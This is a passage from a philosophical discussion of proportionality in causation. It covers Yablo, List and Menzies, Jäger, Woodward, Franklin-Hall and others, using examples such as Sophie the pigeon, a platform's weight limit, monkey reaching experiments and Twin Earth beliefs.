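The label "realisation-sensitive" can also be misleading. By List and Menzies's definition, the relation between red and the peck is realisation-sensitive here, although Sophie would peck at any red target. It counts as sensitive only because none of the nearest worlds without scarlet contains another red. Likewise, if the woman had no x-fibres, and the nearest worlds without c-fibre firing were also without pain, c-fibre firing would count as a difference-maker even if any realiser of the pain would have made her wince.

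List and Menzies allow the similarity relation to vary with context, so they could reply that worlds where the target is another shade of red should count as near no matter what is in the box. But then similarity no longer tracks what would have happened if the target had not been scarlet, and they would have to say what it does track.

Jäger's other objection concerns the size of the innermost sphere. A man waves for a taxi. It seems that his intention to wave for a taxi made the difference, and that the more general property of intending to wave did not, since he might have intended to wave to a friend. Whether the account agrees depends on how far the innermost sphere extends:

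- If he waves for a taxi in every world inside it, both properties are difference-makers.
- If it also includes worlds where he waves to a friend, only the intention to wave for a taxi is.
- If it also includes worlds where he intends to wave for a taxi but something distracts him, neither is.

Jäger argues that nothing fixes the right size. He uses a bet to illustrate that our ordinary use of conditionals does not fix it. Anna bets Beth a dollar that the light would come on if she flicked the switch. She flicks it and the light comes on. Beth cannot refuse to pay on the grounds that the cable is brittle and the light could easily have stayed off. So an ordinary conditional seems to be true whenever both its parts are true, as strong centring implies.

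Jäger also does not accept List and Menzies's theoretical reasons for weak centring. They note that some differences between worlds do not count towards dissimilarity, and infer that worlds which differ from ours only in those respects belong in the innermost sphere. Jäger replies, following Lewis, that there may be no such worlds. List and Menzies also appeal to a fallacy. Tea with sugar in it would taste sweet, but it does not follow that tea with sugar and castor oil in it would taste sweet. With strong centring, this inference cannot lead from a truth to a falsehood when both ingredients are actually in the tea, but List and Menzies think it should be equally bad whether or not they are. Jäger sees no reason why it should, because finding both ingredients in a cup of sweet tea is good evidence that tea with both would taste sweet.

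The bet is good evidence about ordinary conditionals, but List and Menzies could state their test without using such conditionals. They first state it in terms of "relevantly similar" situations, and they could require that the effect occurs in all such situations where the cause is present. That would answer Beth, but it would not help her with her bet, which was about what would happen and not about what made a difference. It also would not settle which situations are relevant. For that, List and Menzies appeal only to context and to the usual practice in particular sciences.

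The problem is most serious for the cases that are supposed to refute exclusion. Suppose a property and its realiser both make a difference to an effect. Jäger shows that we can always leave only one of them as a difference-maker by adding to the innermost sphere one world where the property is present without that realiser. If the effect is absent there, the property fails the presence condition, and if it occurs, the realiser fails the absence condition. In the case of the x-fibres, adding a world where they take over turns the second row of the table into the third. Without an independent reason to leave that world out, the case is weak evidence that exclusion is false.

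### Jäger's alternative

Jäger replaces both conditions with a version of Yablo's. A cause must be required for its effect, and it must be enough, which for Jäger means that no more specific event is required. These conditions work with strong centring, so the size of the innermost sphere no longer matters.

Jäger proposes to ignore "badly disjunctive" events, such as the target's being red or having a worm on it. These are roughly events that are much less natural than each of their disjuncts. Matthew McGrath had worried in 1998 that a ban on disjunctions would also exclude pain, if pain is a disjunction of its possible realisers. Jäger answers that pain does not seem less natural than the immensely detailed neural states that can realise it, and may well be more natural.

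On this account, the exclusion principle for difference-makers is true, because a property and its realiser can never both be proportional to the same effect. Jäger can still accept mental causes, because he gives up the claim that every physical effect with a cause has a microphysical difference-maker.

Exclusion follows directly from the account's definitions, so this does not show that it is true independently of the account. Jäger claims only that the principle remains "an attractive open possibility". The second row of the table is a reason for doubt. In that case, c-fibre firing is plausibly required for the wince, so on his account the pain is not enough and did not cause it. Yet the woman's x-fibres played no part this morning, and it is natural to say that she winced because it hurt. List and Menzies can agree, but only if they can justify keeping the innermost sphere small.

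### Zhong's two conditions without proportionality

Lei Zhong also defines causation by a presence condition and an absence condition, but denies that they amount to proportionality. In *Sophisticated Exclusion and Sophisticated Causation* (2014), Zhong states them in terms of interventions, which are idealised experiments that set one variable while holding the other relevant ones fixed. Zhong wanted to refute a version of the exclusion argument that adds the premise that whatever causes a property also causes either its realiser or the properties that supervene on it.

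*Causal Exclusion and the Limits of Proportionality* (McDonnell 2017) illustrates how this premise can fail. Pressing a button makes a machine show a pigeon a red target, but the shade can vary. Today the target is scarlet. The press caused the target to be red but not to be scarlet, because the same press might have produced crimson. If the machine shows green and blue targets until someone presses the button, the press did not cause the target to be coloured either. An event can therefore cause a property at one level without causing the properties above or below it.

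Zhong did not want mental causes to exclude physical ones when the effect is physical, because he thought this would violate the causal completeness of physics. McDonnell observes that the two conditions do not by themselves prevent such exclusion. Even then, physics may still be causally complete, since the excluded realiser can be sufficient for the effect.

Zhong (2022), in *Why Causation is Biconditional but not Proportional*, argues that some philosophers confuse this "biconditional" account with the proportionality constraint, and that the biconditional account fits our reliable causal judgements better. Lewis's classic theory emphasised only the absence condition, whereas Zhong gives both conditions equal weight. According to the survey *Proportionality in Causation, Part I*, the version of proportionality that Zhong rejects is the one based on screening off.

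The trainers' box supports the claim that the two accounts differ, at least if we evaluate the conditions by nearest worlds. When the only other target is green, red and scarlet both meet the presence and absence conditions, but only red is proportional. It is less clear that the biconditional account fits our judgements better, since anyone who thinks scarlet was needlessly specific will prefer proportionality here. The biconditional account does better in the case of the disconnected x-fibres, because it can count the pain as a cause of the wince alongside the c-fibre firing.

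## Does the verdict depend on how the alternatives are described?

If Sophie's target had not been scarlet, it might have been crimson, and she would still have pecked, or green, and she would not have. To test what would have happened without the cause, we therefore need a way to specify which alternatives matter. James Woodward, a philosopher of science, has developed a version of proportionality in which anyone who makes a causal claim has to list the alternatives.

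### Causes as variables

In Woodward's theory, causes and effects are variables. A variable is anything that can be in at least two states, called its values. X causes Y if, in some background circumstances, a possible intervention on X would change Y. Interventions are the idealised experiments in Zhong's conditions, and they change X so that any change in Y happens only through the change in X. Pushing down a barometer's needle by hand is an intervention on the needle. It doesn't bring on a storm, so the needle's position does not cause storms, although low readings often precede them.

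Woodward's *Mental Causation and Neural Mechanisms* (2008) applies this theory to the exclusion argument. Something counts as a cause if a single intervention on it changes the effect. Changing Sophie's target from green to scarlet makes her peck, and so does changing it from some other colour to red. The shade and the redness are therefore both causes, and neither excludes the other. Woodward then uses proportionality to choose between true causal claims, and regards it as a virtue of explanations.

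In his 2010 definition, the cause variable should convey accurate information about the conditions under which the effect takes each of its values, and no other information. Ideally, then, each value of the cause goes with a different value of the effect.

### The platform

Suppose that a platform supports any weight up to 1,000 kg and collapses under anything heavier. Someone puts 1,600 kg on it, and it collapses. The effect variable has two values, collapse and no collapse, but there are many ways to divide up the possible weights. *Proportionality in Causation, Part I* draws three criteria from Woodward's papers:

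- Exhaustiveness: the variable's values cover the relevant possible situations.
- Accuracy: the rule that links the variable to the effect gives the right result in the situations it covers.
- Parsimony: different values of the cause go with different values of the effect.

Four variables for the weight then score as follows:

| Values | Exhaustive? | Accurate? | Parsimonious? |
|---|---|---|---|
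| Above 1,000 kg, or not | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1,600 kg or 800 kg | No. It leaves out 1,200 kg, for example. | Yes | Yes |
| 1,600 kg, or any other weight | Yes | No. The platform would also collapse under 1,200 kg. | Yes |
| The exact weight | Yes | Yes | No. 1,200 kg and 1,600 kg have the same result. |

Only the first variable meets all three criteria, so it is the proportional one. The third still counts as a cause, because replacing the 1,600 kg with 800 kg would prevent the collapse.

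Even the first variable is accurate only if we ignore some possibilities. A 1 kg bomb would also bring the platform down, although it weighs well under the limit. The survey excludes this case as irrelevant, which seems reasonable, but notes that relevance is hard to define.

### The monkey's intention

Woodward's mental example, which List and Menzies took over from him, is a monkey that intends to reach for a particular target. One variable has a value for each target the monkey might intend to reach for, and another has a value for each exact pattern of neural firing. If every pattern that realises a given intention would lead to the same reach, the firing variable, like the exact weight, is accurate and exhaustive but makes distinctions that don't affect where the monkey reaches. The intention is then the proportional cause.

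The evidence comes from the same Caltech recordings. Musallam, Corneil and colleagues (2004), in *Cognitive Control Signals for Neural Prosthetics*, wanted to find out whether paralysed people might one day operate devices by intending to reach for something. They implanted electrodes in the parietal cortex of three monkeys, mostly in the parietal reach region, and also in the dorsal premotor cortex of one.

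Each session had two parts. In the first, a target flashed on a screen for 300 milliseconds. The monkey waited between 1.2 and 1.8 seconds and then reached for where the target had been. The researchers recorded 20 or 30 reaches in each direction to learn what activity went with each target. In the second part, the monkey again saw a target and waited, but a program predicted the intended target from 900 milliseconds of activity during the wait. If the prediction was right, a cursor appeared at the target and the monkey got its reward without moving. The researchers aborted any trial in which the monkey moved its hand while waiting, so the predictions were based only on activity that preceded any movement.

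They reported three representative sessions with one monkey:

| Area | Neurons | Targets | Trials | Correct | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parietal reach region | 8 | 4 | 250 | 64.4% | 25% |
| Parietal reach region | 8 | 6 | 275 | 63.6% | 17% |
| Dorsal premotor cortex | 16 | 8 | 310 | 67.5% | 12.5% |

The figure of 67.5%, which List and Menzies cite, therefore comes from the premotor cortex and not from the parietal reach region.

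Another series of experiments is more relevant to multiple realisability. In these, the size of the flashed target indicated whether the reward would be large or small, likely or unlikely, or orange juice or water, depending on the session. Firing in the parietal reach region differed more sharply between targets when the monkey expected the reward it preferred. The same intended target therefore went with systematically different firing. From this activity, the researchers could identify which of four targets the monkey intended to reach and which of two rewards it expected. They got both right 51.2% of the time, against a chance level of 12.5%.

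This is good evidence that one intention can occur with different firing patterns, but weaker evidence that the differences between the patterns make no difference to behaviour. The monkeys also reacted faster when they expected the better reward, so whatever varied with the firing may have affected when they reached, even if not where. Their mental states also differed, since they expected different rewards. Woodward's theory requires an intervention on the firing pattern itself, which the researchers did not attempt.

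### Scarlet or cyan

One variable in the platform table has only two values, 1,600 kg and 800 kg. It fails only the exhaustiveness requirement, which the 2010 definition of proportionality does not clearly include. Franklin-Hall (2014) bases an objection on variables of this kind in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*.

Defenders of proportionality usually compare "red or not red" with "scarlet or not scarlet". The second variable is inaccurate because a crimson target is not scarlet and Sophie would peck at it. But suppose we contrast scarlet only with cyan, a greenish blue:

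- The target is scarlet (rather than cyan), so Sophie pecks (rather than not pecking).
- The target is red (rather than not red), so Sophie pecks (rather than not pecking).

Each claim pairs two values of the cause with two values of the effect, and intervening on the cause would change the effect as stated. Both claims satisfy the definition, so it gives no reason to prefer red.

Franklin-Hall's general method for constructing such cases is to contrast what actually happened just before the effect, in as much detail as we like, with one equally detailed situation in which the effect would not have occurred. For the woman who stubbed her toe, we can contrast her exact firing pattern, P, with the exact pattern in her brain a minute earlier, when nothing hurt. She winces with the first pattern but not the second, so a variable with these two patterns as its values is as proportional to the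 wince as the pain is. Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober had raised a similar worry in "Against Proportionality" (2012). Franklin-Hall reports that they blame the contrastive side of counterfactual theories, on which a cause makes a difference only in comparison with some alternative.

This objection does not apply to Yablo's own test, which depends on whether Sophie would have pecked at a target that was red but not scarlet. The answer is the same even if someone mentions only cyan as an alternative. Woodward's definition is vulnerable to the objection because it evaluates each variable separately, without comparing it with a more general one.

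One reply is to build the contrast into the definition by always pairing a cause with its own absence. The alternative to scarlet is then "not scarlet", and the variable fails as before. This gives the right result, but Woodward lets any variable with two values be a cause, so the pairing needs further justification.

Another reply is to also require exhaustiveness. Woodward seems to have wanted something like this, since he complained that an explanation citing scarlet leaves out what Sophie would do with other reds. Franklin-Hall answers that this requirement would favour too broad a variable, because one that lumps red targets together with everything else that would make a pigeon peck covers even more possibilities.

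Woodward's notion of stability does not seem to correct this. A causal relation is stable if it would still hold under many changes in background conditions. Red targets make Sophie peck only if there is light and her optic nerve is intact, while whether she smells food might depend on how the air circulates. A variable that combines red targets with food depends on both sets of conditions, so its relation to pecking is less stable than that of red alone. But Franklin-Hall points out that one can write the background conditions into the variable, so that its first value is "a red target in good light with the optic nerve intact, or food in moving air", and so on for every other route to a peck. No background conditions would then be left to disturb the relation.

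Franklin-Hall concludes that interventionists need to restrict which variables are admissible. The restriction could be pragmatic, or it could be metaphysical, such as a requirement that variables track natural properties. Woodward has wanted to avoid metaphysical restrictions.

### Woodward gives up parsimony

Woodward revised the definition in 2018 and in his book *Causation with a Human Face* (2021). In the new version, a choice of variable is more proportional the more it avoids implying falsehoods, or leaving out information, about how the effect depends on the cause. "Scarlet or cyan" now ranks below "red or not red", because it omits what Sophie would do with crimson, olive and every other colour.

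The new definition does not require parsimony, which is a drawback. The exact weight on the platform, together with the rule that anything above 1,000 kg causes a collapse, involves no falsity and no omission, so it is exactly as proportional as "above 1,000 kg, or not". *Proportionality in Causation, Part I* observes that this seems to remove any preference for the more general cause. Kinney and Lombrozo, in *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality*, give the example of a light controlled by either an ordinary switch or a dial with ten positions, five for on and five for off. By the new definition, the dial's position and the switch's position are equally good choices of variable, which Kinney and Lombrozo consider an improvement.

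Hitchcock, in *Proportionality and Causal Dependence*, explains why the exact value can do so well. A hook holds pictures of up to 20 pounds, and a picture weighing 32 pounds falls off the wall. Let W be the picture's weight in pounds, and let F be 1 if it falls and 0 if it doesn't. A full explanation is then:

1. W = 32
2. F = g(W), where g(W) is 1 if W is above 20 and 0 otherwise
3. So F = 1

The first line states what happened, and the second states how the effect depends on the cause. In a sentence such as "the picture's weighing more than 20 pounds caused it to fall", one phrase has to convey both, and a phrase that gives the exact weight conveys the dependence badly. Hitchcock thinks Yablo's principle, and almost every later version of it, rests on the unstated assumption that the two cannot be conveyed separately.

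Hitchcock even sees a reason to prefer the exact weight, which also determines what the picture costs to ship, whether he can lift it, and whether a stronger hook would hold it. Knowing that the picture weighs more than 20 pounds is useful only for this hook. The same consideration could favour the woman's brain state, which affects the trace on a scanner and exactly how her face moves, as well as whether she winces.

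Woodward accepts most of this in his reply, but maintains that we can still use proportionality to judge when further detail is unnecessary. For example, the pressure of a dilute gas depends, to a very good approximation, only on its temperature and volume. Once we have specified these, the positions of the molecules make no further difference to the pressure, so we don't need to include them, though it would not be a mistake to do so.

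If the pain is like the temperature, explaining the wince by the pain leaves out nothing that matters to the wince. That is a useful answer to anyone who thinks only the neurologist's explanation is complete. But it falls short of Yablo's claim, because a neurologist who cites P and knows which patterns produce winces has an equally proportional explanation. The revised definition therefore allows us to cite the pain but gives us no reason to prefer it.

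### McDonald's two requirements

Jennifer McDonald (2018), in *The Proportionality of Common Sense Causal Claims*, keeps the one-to-one requirement but restricts the variables. She proposes that the values of any variable in a causal model must be exhaustive, so that the thing in question has at least one of them, and exclusive, so that it has at most one. "Scarlet or red" is not exclusive, since a scarlet target is both. "Scarlet or cyan" is not exhaustive if the target could have been olive.

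Both rules are relative to what McDonald calls a modal context, the set of possible situations that a causal claim concerns. If the claim concerns chips from a factory that makes paint chips only in scarlet and cyan, "scarlet or cyan" is exhaustive, and Sophie would not have pecked if the chip had not been scarlet. If the claim concerns paint chips in general, "scarlet or cyan" is not exhaustive, and Franklin-Hall's example is not a legitimate competitor to "red or not red".

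This answers the objection as Franklin-Hall states it. McDonald adds that two variables compete only if both are exhaustive in the same context, and that "scarlet or cyan" and "red or not red" are never both exhaustive in the same context. The second claim seems wrong, because any chip from the factory is either red or not red. In that context both variables are exhaustive and both match Sophie's pecking one to one, so they tie, for the same reason that ordinary dependence could not separate red from scarlet when the trainers owned only a scarlet target and a green one.

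McDonald could accept the tie, because she says that which cause is proportional depends on the context. But the tie is harder to accept given her view that only proportional factors are genuine causes. Whether the chip's being scarlet caused Sophie to peck would then depend on whether the speaker has one factory in mind or all paint chips. In *Strong Proportionality and Causal Claims* (2020), McDonald uses the same two requirements to answer further objections to this strict view.

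### When the effect is a matter of chance

In the examples so far, each value of the cause has either produced the effect or not. Real neurons and muscles are less reliable, so a definition of proportionality that covers them has to use probabilities. *Proportionality, Determinate Intervention Effects, and High-Level Causation* provides one by combining Yablo's idea with a machine learning method called causal feature learning. Krzysztof Chalupka and colleagues invented the method to find the large-scale cause of a behaviour in very detailed data. For example, when a self-driving car stops, the data may be an array of pixels and the large-scale cause a red traffic light.

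The method begins with the most detailed states of the cause. For Sophie, these could be points on a colour wheel from 0 to 360 degrees. Let P(E | do(x)) be the probability of the effect when someone sets the cause to x by an intervention, as opposed to merely observing x. Two detailed states belong together exactly when they give the effect the same probability:

x₁ ~ x₂ if and only if P(E | do(x₁)) = P(E | do(x₂))

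The pigeon pecks at every red with probability 1 and at every other hue with probability 0, so the method divides the colour wheel into red and not red. Suppose another pigeon pecks at any red with probability 0.9, at any orange with probability 0.4, and at nothing else. "Not red" would then group oranges with greens, although they have different effects on this pigeon. The right variable for it has three values: red, orange and everything else.

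An instruction to show Sophie the pigeon something red is ambiguous, because many shades would satisfy it, but it still has a determinate effect if all of them give a peck the same probability. The paper argues that having a determinate effect is the probabilistic counterpart of Yablo's "enough". A proportional cause variable is then the coarsest one whose values all have determinate effects. This definition also corrects the usual diagnosis of the variable "scarlet or not scarlet". The variable's first value is too specific, but its second is too general, because crimson and cyan are both ways of not being scarlet and Sophie responds to them differently.

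The definition deals with Franklin-Hall's example by restoring the comparison between variables. Scarlet is a way of being red and cyan is a way of being not red, so "scarlet or cyan" is a finer version of "red or not red". Both variables have determinate effects, so the definition favours the coarser one. For the same reason, it favours "above 1,000 kg, or not" over the exact weight.

The paper also argues that the coarser variable is preferable because claims about it are more informative. Suppose that whether a target is red has a determinate effect on whether Sophie pecks. Then a peck has one probability for all shades of red and a different one for all other colours. Changing a target from cyan to scarlet therefore makes a difference, as does changing it from lime to crimson. The reverse inference fails, since a pigeon that pecked only at scarlet would also distinguish scarlet from cyan.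 Shapiro and Sober had shown in 2007 that if a large-scale variable makes a difference to an effect, so does the small-scale variable underlying it. The paper calls it "a little ironic" that their result supports proportionality, given that they later argued against the principle.

This justification works for bare claims of the form "X is a cause of Y", but Hitchcock's three-line explanation also includes the rule. Someone who knows the exact weight and the rule can work out everything that follows from "above 20 pounds, or not". The paper allows that its argument covers only certain kinds of causal claim. Its definition is also relative to a chosen space of possibilities, here the colours, so it still depends on the choice that McDonald assigns to context.

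For the woman's pain, the requirement of equal probabilities is very strict. If one realiser gives a wince a probability of 0.97 and another gives it 0.96, the pain has no determinate effect on whether she winces, and under the definition we must separate the two realisers. The recordings of monkeys show that realisers can differ in this way. The program identified the intended target more often when the monkey expected the better reward, by a median of 8.1% in sessions where the size of the reward varied. The same intention therefore gave different chances of moving the cursor, depending on the accompanying activity.

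Kinney and Lombrozo think people often ignore such differences for good reason. Suppose smoking 20 Marlboros a day for ten years carried a slightly higher risk of lung cancer than smoking 20 of another brand. Proportionality, strictly applied, would favour a variable that distinguishes the brands. But someone who wants to avoid cancer needs only the advice not to smoke, and might reasonably pay nothing to learn how the brands differ. Kinney and Lombrozo suggest that a theory of causal grain should let us discard information when it matters little to our goals. Woodward replies that such trade-offs are probably common, but doubts that there is one correct standard for making them. If Kinney and Lombrozo are right, the pain can still be the best variable for explaining the wince when its realisers differ slightly, but partly because of what we want from an explanation.

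### Choosing the effect

Yablo's test is used to find a cause at the right level of detail for a given effect. One can also start with a cause and ask how specific its effect should be. Eberhardt, Fang and Zhang (2024), in *Proportionality and the Effect-of-Cause Question*, argue that solving the first problem does not settle the second. Suppose trainers can give Sophie scarlet food and want to know what effect its being scarlet will have. The food's being scarlet is not proportional to her pecking, and it may not be proportional to anything else she does. But "no effect" would be a bad answer, because giving her the food makes her peck.

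They propose a rule that mirrors the one for causes. The best answer is the most specific effect on which the cause has a determinate influence. The food's being scarlet has a determinate influence on whether Sophie pecks at it and on whether she touches it in any way. Pecking is the more specific effect, so it is the better answer.

The rule suggests why mental causes tend to have mental or behavioural effects. The woman's pain may well have a determinate influence on whether she winces, but it has no determinate influence on the exact path her face takes, so under the rule the cause of that path is her brain state. As Eberhardt and his co-authors note, a cause and its effect usually have a similar grain, though only experiments can show what the right grain is in a given case.

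The rule for effects has some difficulties that the rule for causes lacks, one of which is that it does not always select a single effect. Suppose a cause can occur in two ways. Four possible outcomes have probabilities of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2 if it occurs in the first way, and 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3 if it occurs in the second. The influence on the four outcomes is ambiguous. If we combine the first outcome with the second and the third with the fourth, each pair has a probability of 0.5 whichever way the cause occurs. The same is true if we combine the first with the third and the second with the fourth. Neither grouping is more specific than the other, so the rule gives no basis for choosing between them.

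The most specific effect may also include distinctions that the cause does not control. In terms of the woman's pain, an example from Eberhardt and colleagues could look like this:

| Cause | No reaction | Frown | Wince, left eye first | Wince, right eye first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pain | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Severe pain | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Mild pain | 0 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Every probability is determinate, so the rule favours all four outcomes. But whenever she winces, the left eye is twice as likely as the right to go first, however severe the pain. The pain affects whether she winces but not which eye goes first. It seems better to merge the last two columns and say the effect is a wince.

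One could go further and merge the frown as well. A reaction would then be certain to follow any pain and certain not to occur without it, but the effect would no longer differ between mild and severe pain. Eberhardt and his co-authors leave this last step optional, for cases where one wants to find a deterministic relation.

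## Do beliefs about the outside world pass the test?

Whether the woman with the stubbed toe is in pain seems to depend only on what is happening inside her, but what people believe and want may also depend on their surroundings. If it does, proportionality appears to count against beliefs and desires as causes of behaviour, because how people's bodies move seems to depend only on what happens inside them.

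### Twin Earth

In *The meaning of 'meaning'*, Putnam (1975) imagines a distant planet, Twin Earth, that is almost exactly like ours. The liquid in its rivers and lakes looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst, but it is not H₂O and has a long, complicated chemical formula that Putnam abbreviates as XYZ. The English speakers on Twin Earth call it "water".

In Putnam's thought experiment, Oscar lives on Earth and has a double on Twin Earth with the same appearance, feelings and interior monologue. In 1750, nobody on either planet knows enough chemistry to tell Earth's water, H₂O, from its Twin Earth counterpart, XYZ. Yet Oscar's word "water" refers to H₂O, while his double's refers to XYZ. If Oscar pointed to some XYZ and said "That's water", he would be wrong. Nothing in their heads accounts for this difference in reference, so Putnam concluded that meanings "just ain't in the head".

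Putnam was writing about words, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About Mental Content* explains how philosophers extend his argument to beliefs. When Oscar sincerely says "water quenches thirst", he expresses a belief about water. His double uses the same sentence to express a belief about XYZ, which Yablo calls "twater". On this view, the content of a belief (what the believer takes to be the case) is partly extrinsic, meaning that it depends partly on things outside the believer.

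Human bodies contain a lot of water, so nobody on Twin Earth could be an exact double of Oscar. Another of Putnam's examples avoids this problem. He could not tell an elm from a beech and had the same concept of both, yet by "elm" he meant elms. If people on Twin Earth had switched the two words, a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of Putnam would have meant beeches by "elm".

### The threat from within

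Suppose that Oscar believes there is water in a glass and reaches for it. His double believes there is twater in a glass and reaches for it too. Let B be Oscar's belief, S the inner state that he shares with his double, and R the reaching. If Oscar had been in S without having B, as he might have been had he grown up on Twin Earth, he would still have reached out:

(S & ¬B) □→ R

S therefore screens off the belief from the reaching. Yablo, whose own example is a desire for water, calls this problem WITHIN, because a state within the person seems to displace the belief or desire. Dretske had argued that one can change or remove a person's extrinsic states without changing what the person has the power to do. Kim asked how facts about distant places and times could help to explain why someone is raising an arm now. Some philosophers who share this worry propose that brain states play the belief's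 causal role, and others propose "narrow" contents, which Oscar and his double have in common.

According to the argument, something in Oscar's head may have made him reach, but the fact that it was a belief about water played no part. PhilPapers' *externalism and mental causation* gives the example of someone who puts a bucket over a fire because she believes the water in it is frozen. We assume the content of her belief mattered, since she would hardly have done this if she had believed the water was already steaming.

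Some philosophers reply that Oscar and his double do different things, because one reaches for water and the other for twater. Yablo accepts this difference but doesn't want to rely on it. Both also simply reach out, and he thinks the belief or desire can cause that too.

The objection is awkward for Yablo because it resembles his own argument about pain. He chose the pain over the exact firing pattern as the cause of the wince because the wince did not require that pattern. Similarly, Oscar's reaching does not seem to require any connection with H₂O.

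### Thick and thin beliefs

Yablo answers that proportionality compares a cause only with more general and more specific versions of itself. S screens off the belief, but this counts against the belief only if S is a more general version of it, which requires that nobody could have the belief without being in S.

Whether a belief about the outside world passes the test depends on how much inner detail it includes. Suppose S is the inner state of taking a glass to contain a clear, drinkable liquid of a familiar kind, and B is the belief that consists of being in S in surroundings where that liquid is H₂O. Having B then guarantees being in S. Yablo calls such a belief thick, because it still includes enough to make up the inner state after its connection to the outside world is removed. He concedes that thick beliefs may well fail the test.

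A thin belief includes much less of a person's internal state. Oscar might believe that there is water in the glass because he can see a clear liquid, or because a friend has told him so in the dark. If he could have the belief without being in S, S is not part of it. S can also occur without the belief, as it does in his double. Neither is a more specific version of the other, so the test does not make them compete as causes.

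Putnam's ignorance about elms makes it plausible that many ordinary beliefs are thin. He could have beliefs about elms while having very little in mind that was specific to them, and a botanist could share some of those beliefs while thinking of elms quite differently.

An opponent could propose something more general than S, such as the disjunction of all the inner states through which anyone could believe that there is water in the glass. Oscar's belief guarantees that this disjunction holds, however thin the belief is. Oscar's double also satisfies the disjunction and reaches out without having the belief. If the disjunction is a legitimate candidate, it is a more general version of the belief and screens the belief off.

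Yablo can exclude the disjunction because he balances proportionality against naturalness, and the disjunction is too long and varied to be a natural property. According to *Proportionality in Causation, Part II*, he holds that the belief and the inner state may each be a "local maximum". Each contains some detail that the behaviour did not require, but removing it would leave something less natural, so both can be good candidates for the cause. The distinction between thick and thin beliefs therefore defeats the objection only when combined with the appeal to naturalness.

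### Superproportionality

To use S against a thin belief, the opponent needs a stronger principle, which Yablo calls superproportionality. It says that c causes e only if:

- no other candidate cause screens off c from e; and
- c screens off every other candidate cause from e.

The ordinary principle makes these demands only for versions of c. Superproportionality makes them for every candidate, however it is related to c.

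Yablo thinks Bertrand Russell relied on something like this in his essay "On the Notion of Cause". Russell argued that there is always some interval between a cause and a later effect, and that something could happen during the interval to prevent the effect, so the cause is not enough by itself. If the cause is a process that takes time, only its later parts seem to matter, because the earlier parts could have been different without changing the effect.

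Superproportionality would leave only simultaneous causes, as the courthouse clock illustrates. The clapper's swing screens off the cogwheel's turning from the boom, but the turning does not screen off the swing, because there would have been no boom if the wheel had turned and the clapper had stuck. The turning fails both parts of superproportionality, so by that test it did not cause the boom. The same reasoning rules out the swing, because the clapper touches the bell later. We can repeat the argument for as long as any time remains between the candidate cause and the effect.

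Russell took this as a reason to give up the notion of a cause altogether. Yablo gives up superproportionality instead, which is surely the better choice, since we are much more confident that clockwork makes clocks boom than that causes must meet both conditions.

Even if the opponent restricts the principle to candidates that occur at the same time, as S and the belief do, irrelevant factors can still disqualify real causes. Suppose Sophie's red target is also shiny. The trainers have only one shiny target of another colour, and it has a grain of corn stuck to it, which she would peck at. So if her target had been shiny but not red, she would still have pecked. Its being shiny therefore screens off its being red, and superproportionality implies that its being red did not cause her to peck, even though she has no interest in whether targets are shiny. Under ordinary proportionality, being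 shiny is not a rival cause, because it is neither a more general nor a more specific version of being red.

### How often would every candidate fail?

Yablo uses a rough calculation to show how demanding the restricted principle is. Suppose n events coincide, and each is a candidate for the cause of e. He assumes that any one of them is as likely as not to screen off any other. To survive comparison with one rival, a candidate must screen off the rival and must not be screened off by it. The chance of this is ½ × ½, or ¼. If comparisons with different rivals are independent, the chance of surviving all n − 1 of them is (¼)ⁿ⁻¹. Yablo then gives the chance that all n candidates are eliminated as:

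(1 − (¼)ⁿ⁻¹)ⁿ

With two candidates this is (¾)², or 56%, and with three it is (15/16)³, or 82%.

The formula multiplies the candidates' chances of elimination as if they were independent, but they are not. A candidate can survive only by screening off all its rivals, which eliminates them, so at most one can survive. We can therefore add the chances of survival instead of multiplying the chances of elimination. The chance that some candidate survives is n(¼)ⁿ⁻¹, and the exact chance that none does is:

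1 − n(¼)ⁿ⁻¹

| Candidates | Chance that all fail, by Yablo's formula | Exact chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56% | 50% |
| 3 | 82% | 81% |
| 4 | 94% | 94% |
| 5 | 98% | 98% |

With two candidates, there are two conditionals, each true or false, which makes four equally likely combinations. Both candidates fail if both conditionals are true, because each candidate screens off the other, and also if both are false, because neither screens off the other. In the remaining two combinations, one candidate passes.

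Yablo correctly points out in a note that the eliminations are not strictly independent, because a candidate that has been eliminated is slightly less likely to have eliminated its rival. He calls his formula "close enough to the truth not to matter". That is right for three or more candidates, and even the six-point error for two candidates does not affect his argument.

His other assumptions matter more. He says any estimate other than one half would only make it more likely that all the candidates fail. This is true if the same estimate p applies to every pair in both directions, because p(1 − p) is never greater than ¼. It may be false if one candidate is better than the rest. Suppose that candidate has a 90% chance of screening off each of two rivals, and each rival has only a 10% chance of screening it off. If these outcomes are independent, it survives both rivals with probability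 0.81², or about 66%. We usually have some reason to favour a candidate, so the percentages in the table are weak evidence of how often real causes would fail.

Yablo allows that the right candidate could pass the test despite the odds, but says it would be completely safe only if it occurred in exactly the same possible worlds as the effect. Any world where the effect occurs without the candidate could count against it, if that is the nearest world where some rival occurs without the candidate. The shiny target with the corn is in such a world. This argument is stronger than the calculation because it doesn't depend on estimated probabilities.

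Ordinary proportionality rules out far fewer candidate causes. A single conditional decides between red and scarlet, so one of the two always remains. Yablo notes that under the ordinary principle, at least four candidates are needed for all of them to eliminate one another, and even then they rarely will.

### When the outside world helps

Yablo's reply so far removes an objection to beliefs as causes, but it doesn't explain why anyone should prefer them to inner states. He addresses this with three models, which he had also given in *The Seven Habits of Highly Effective Thinkers*, of how an extrinsic cause could fit its effect better than an inner state.

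In the unity model, the outside world unites inner states that otherwise have little in common. Yablo gets anxious whenever he believes he is in Paris. One inner attitude that could make him anxious is taking himself to be in a place of wine, baguettes and unfiltered cigarettes, but he would be just as anxious if he thought of himself as being in Paris in any of countless other ways. No natural description of his inner life covers all these attitudes. They belong together because they are all ways of believing he is in Paris. Yablo takes the idea from W. V. Quine, who made a similar point about a cat that wants to get onto a roof.

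This explains why the belief is a better candidate for the cause of the anxiety than any one of the inner states. It does not show that Paris itself makes a difference to the anxiety, because Yablo's double would feel just as anxious in Twin Paris. An opponent could say that the belief is only a convenient way of picking out the inner states that cause the anxiety.

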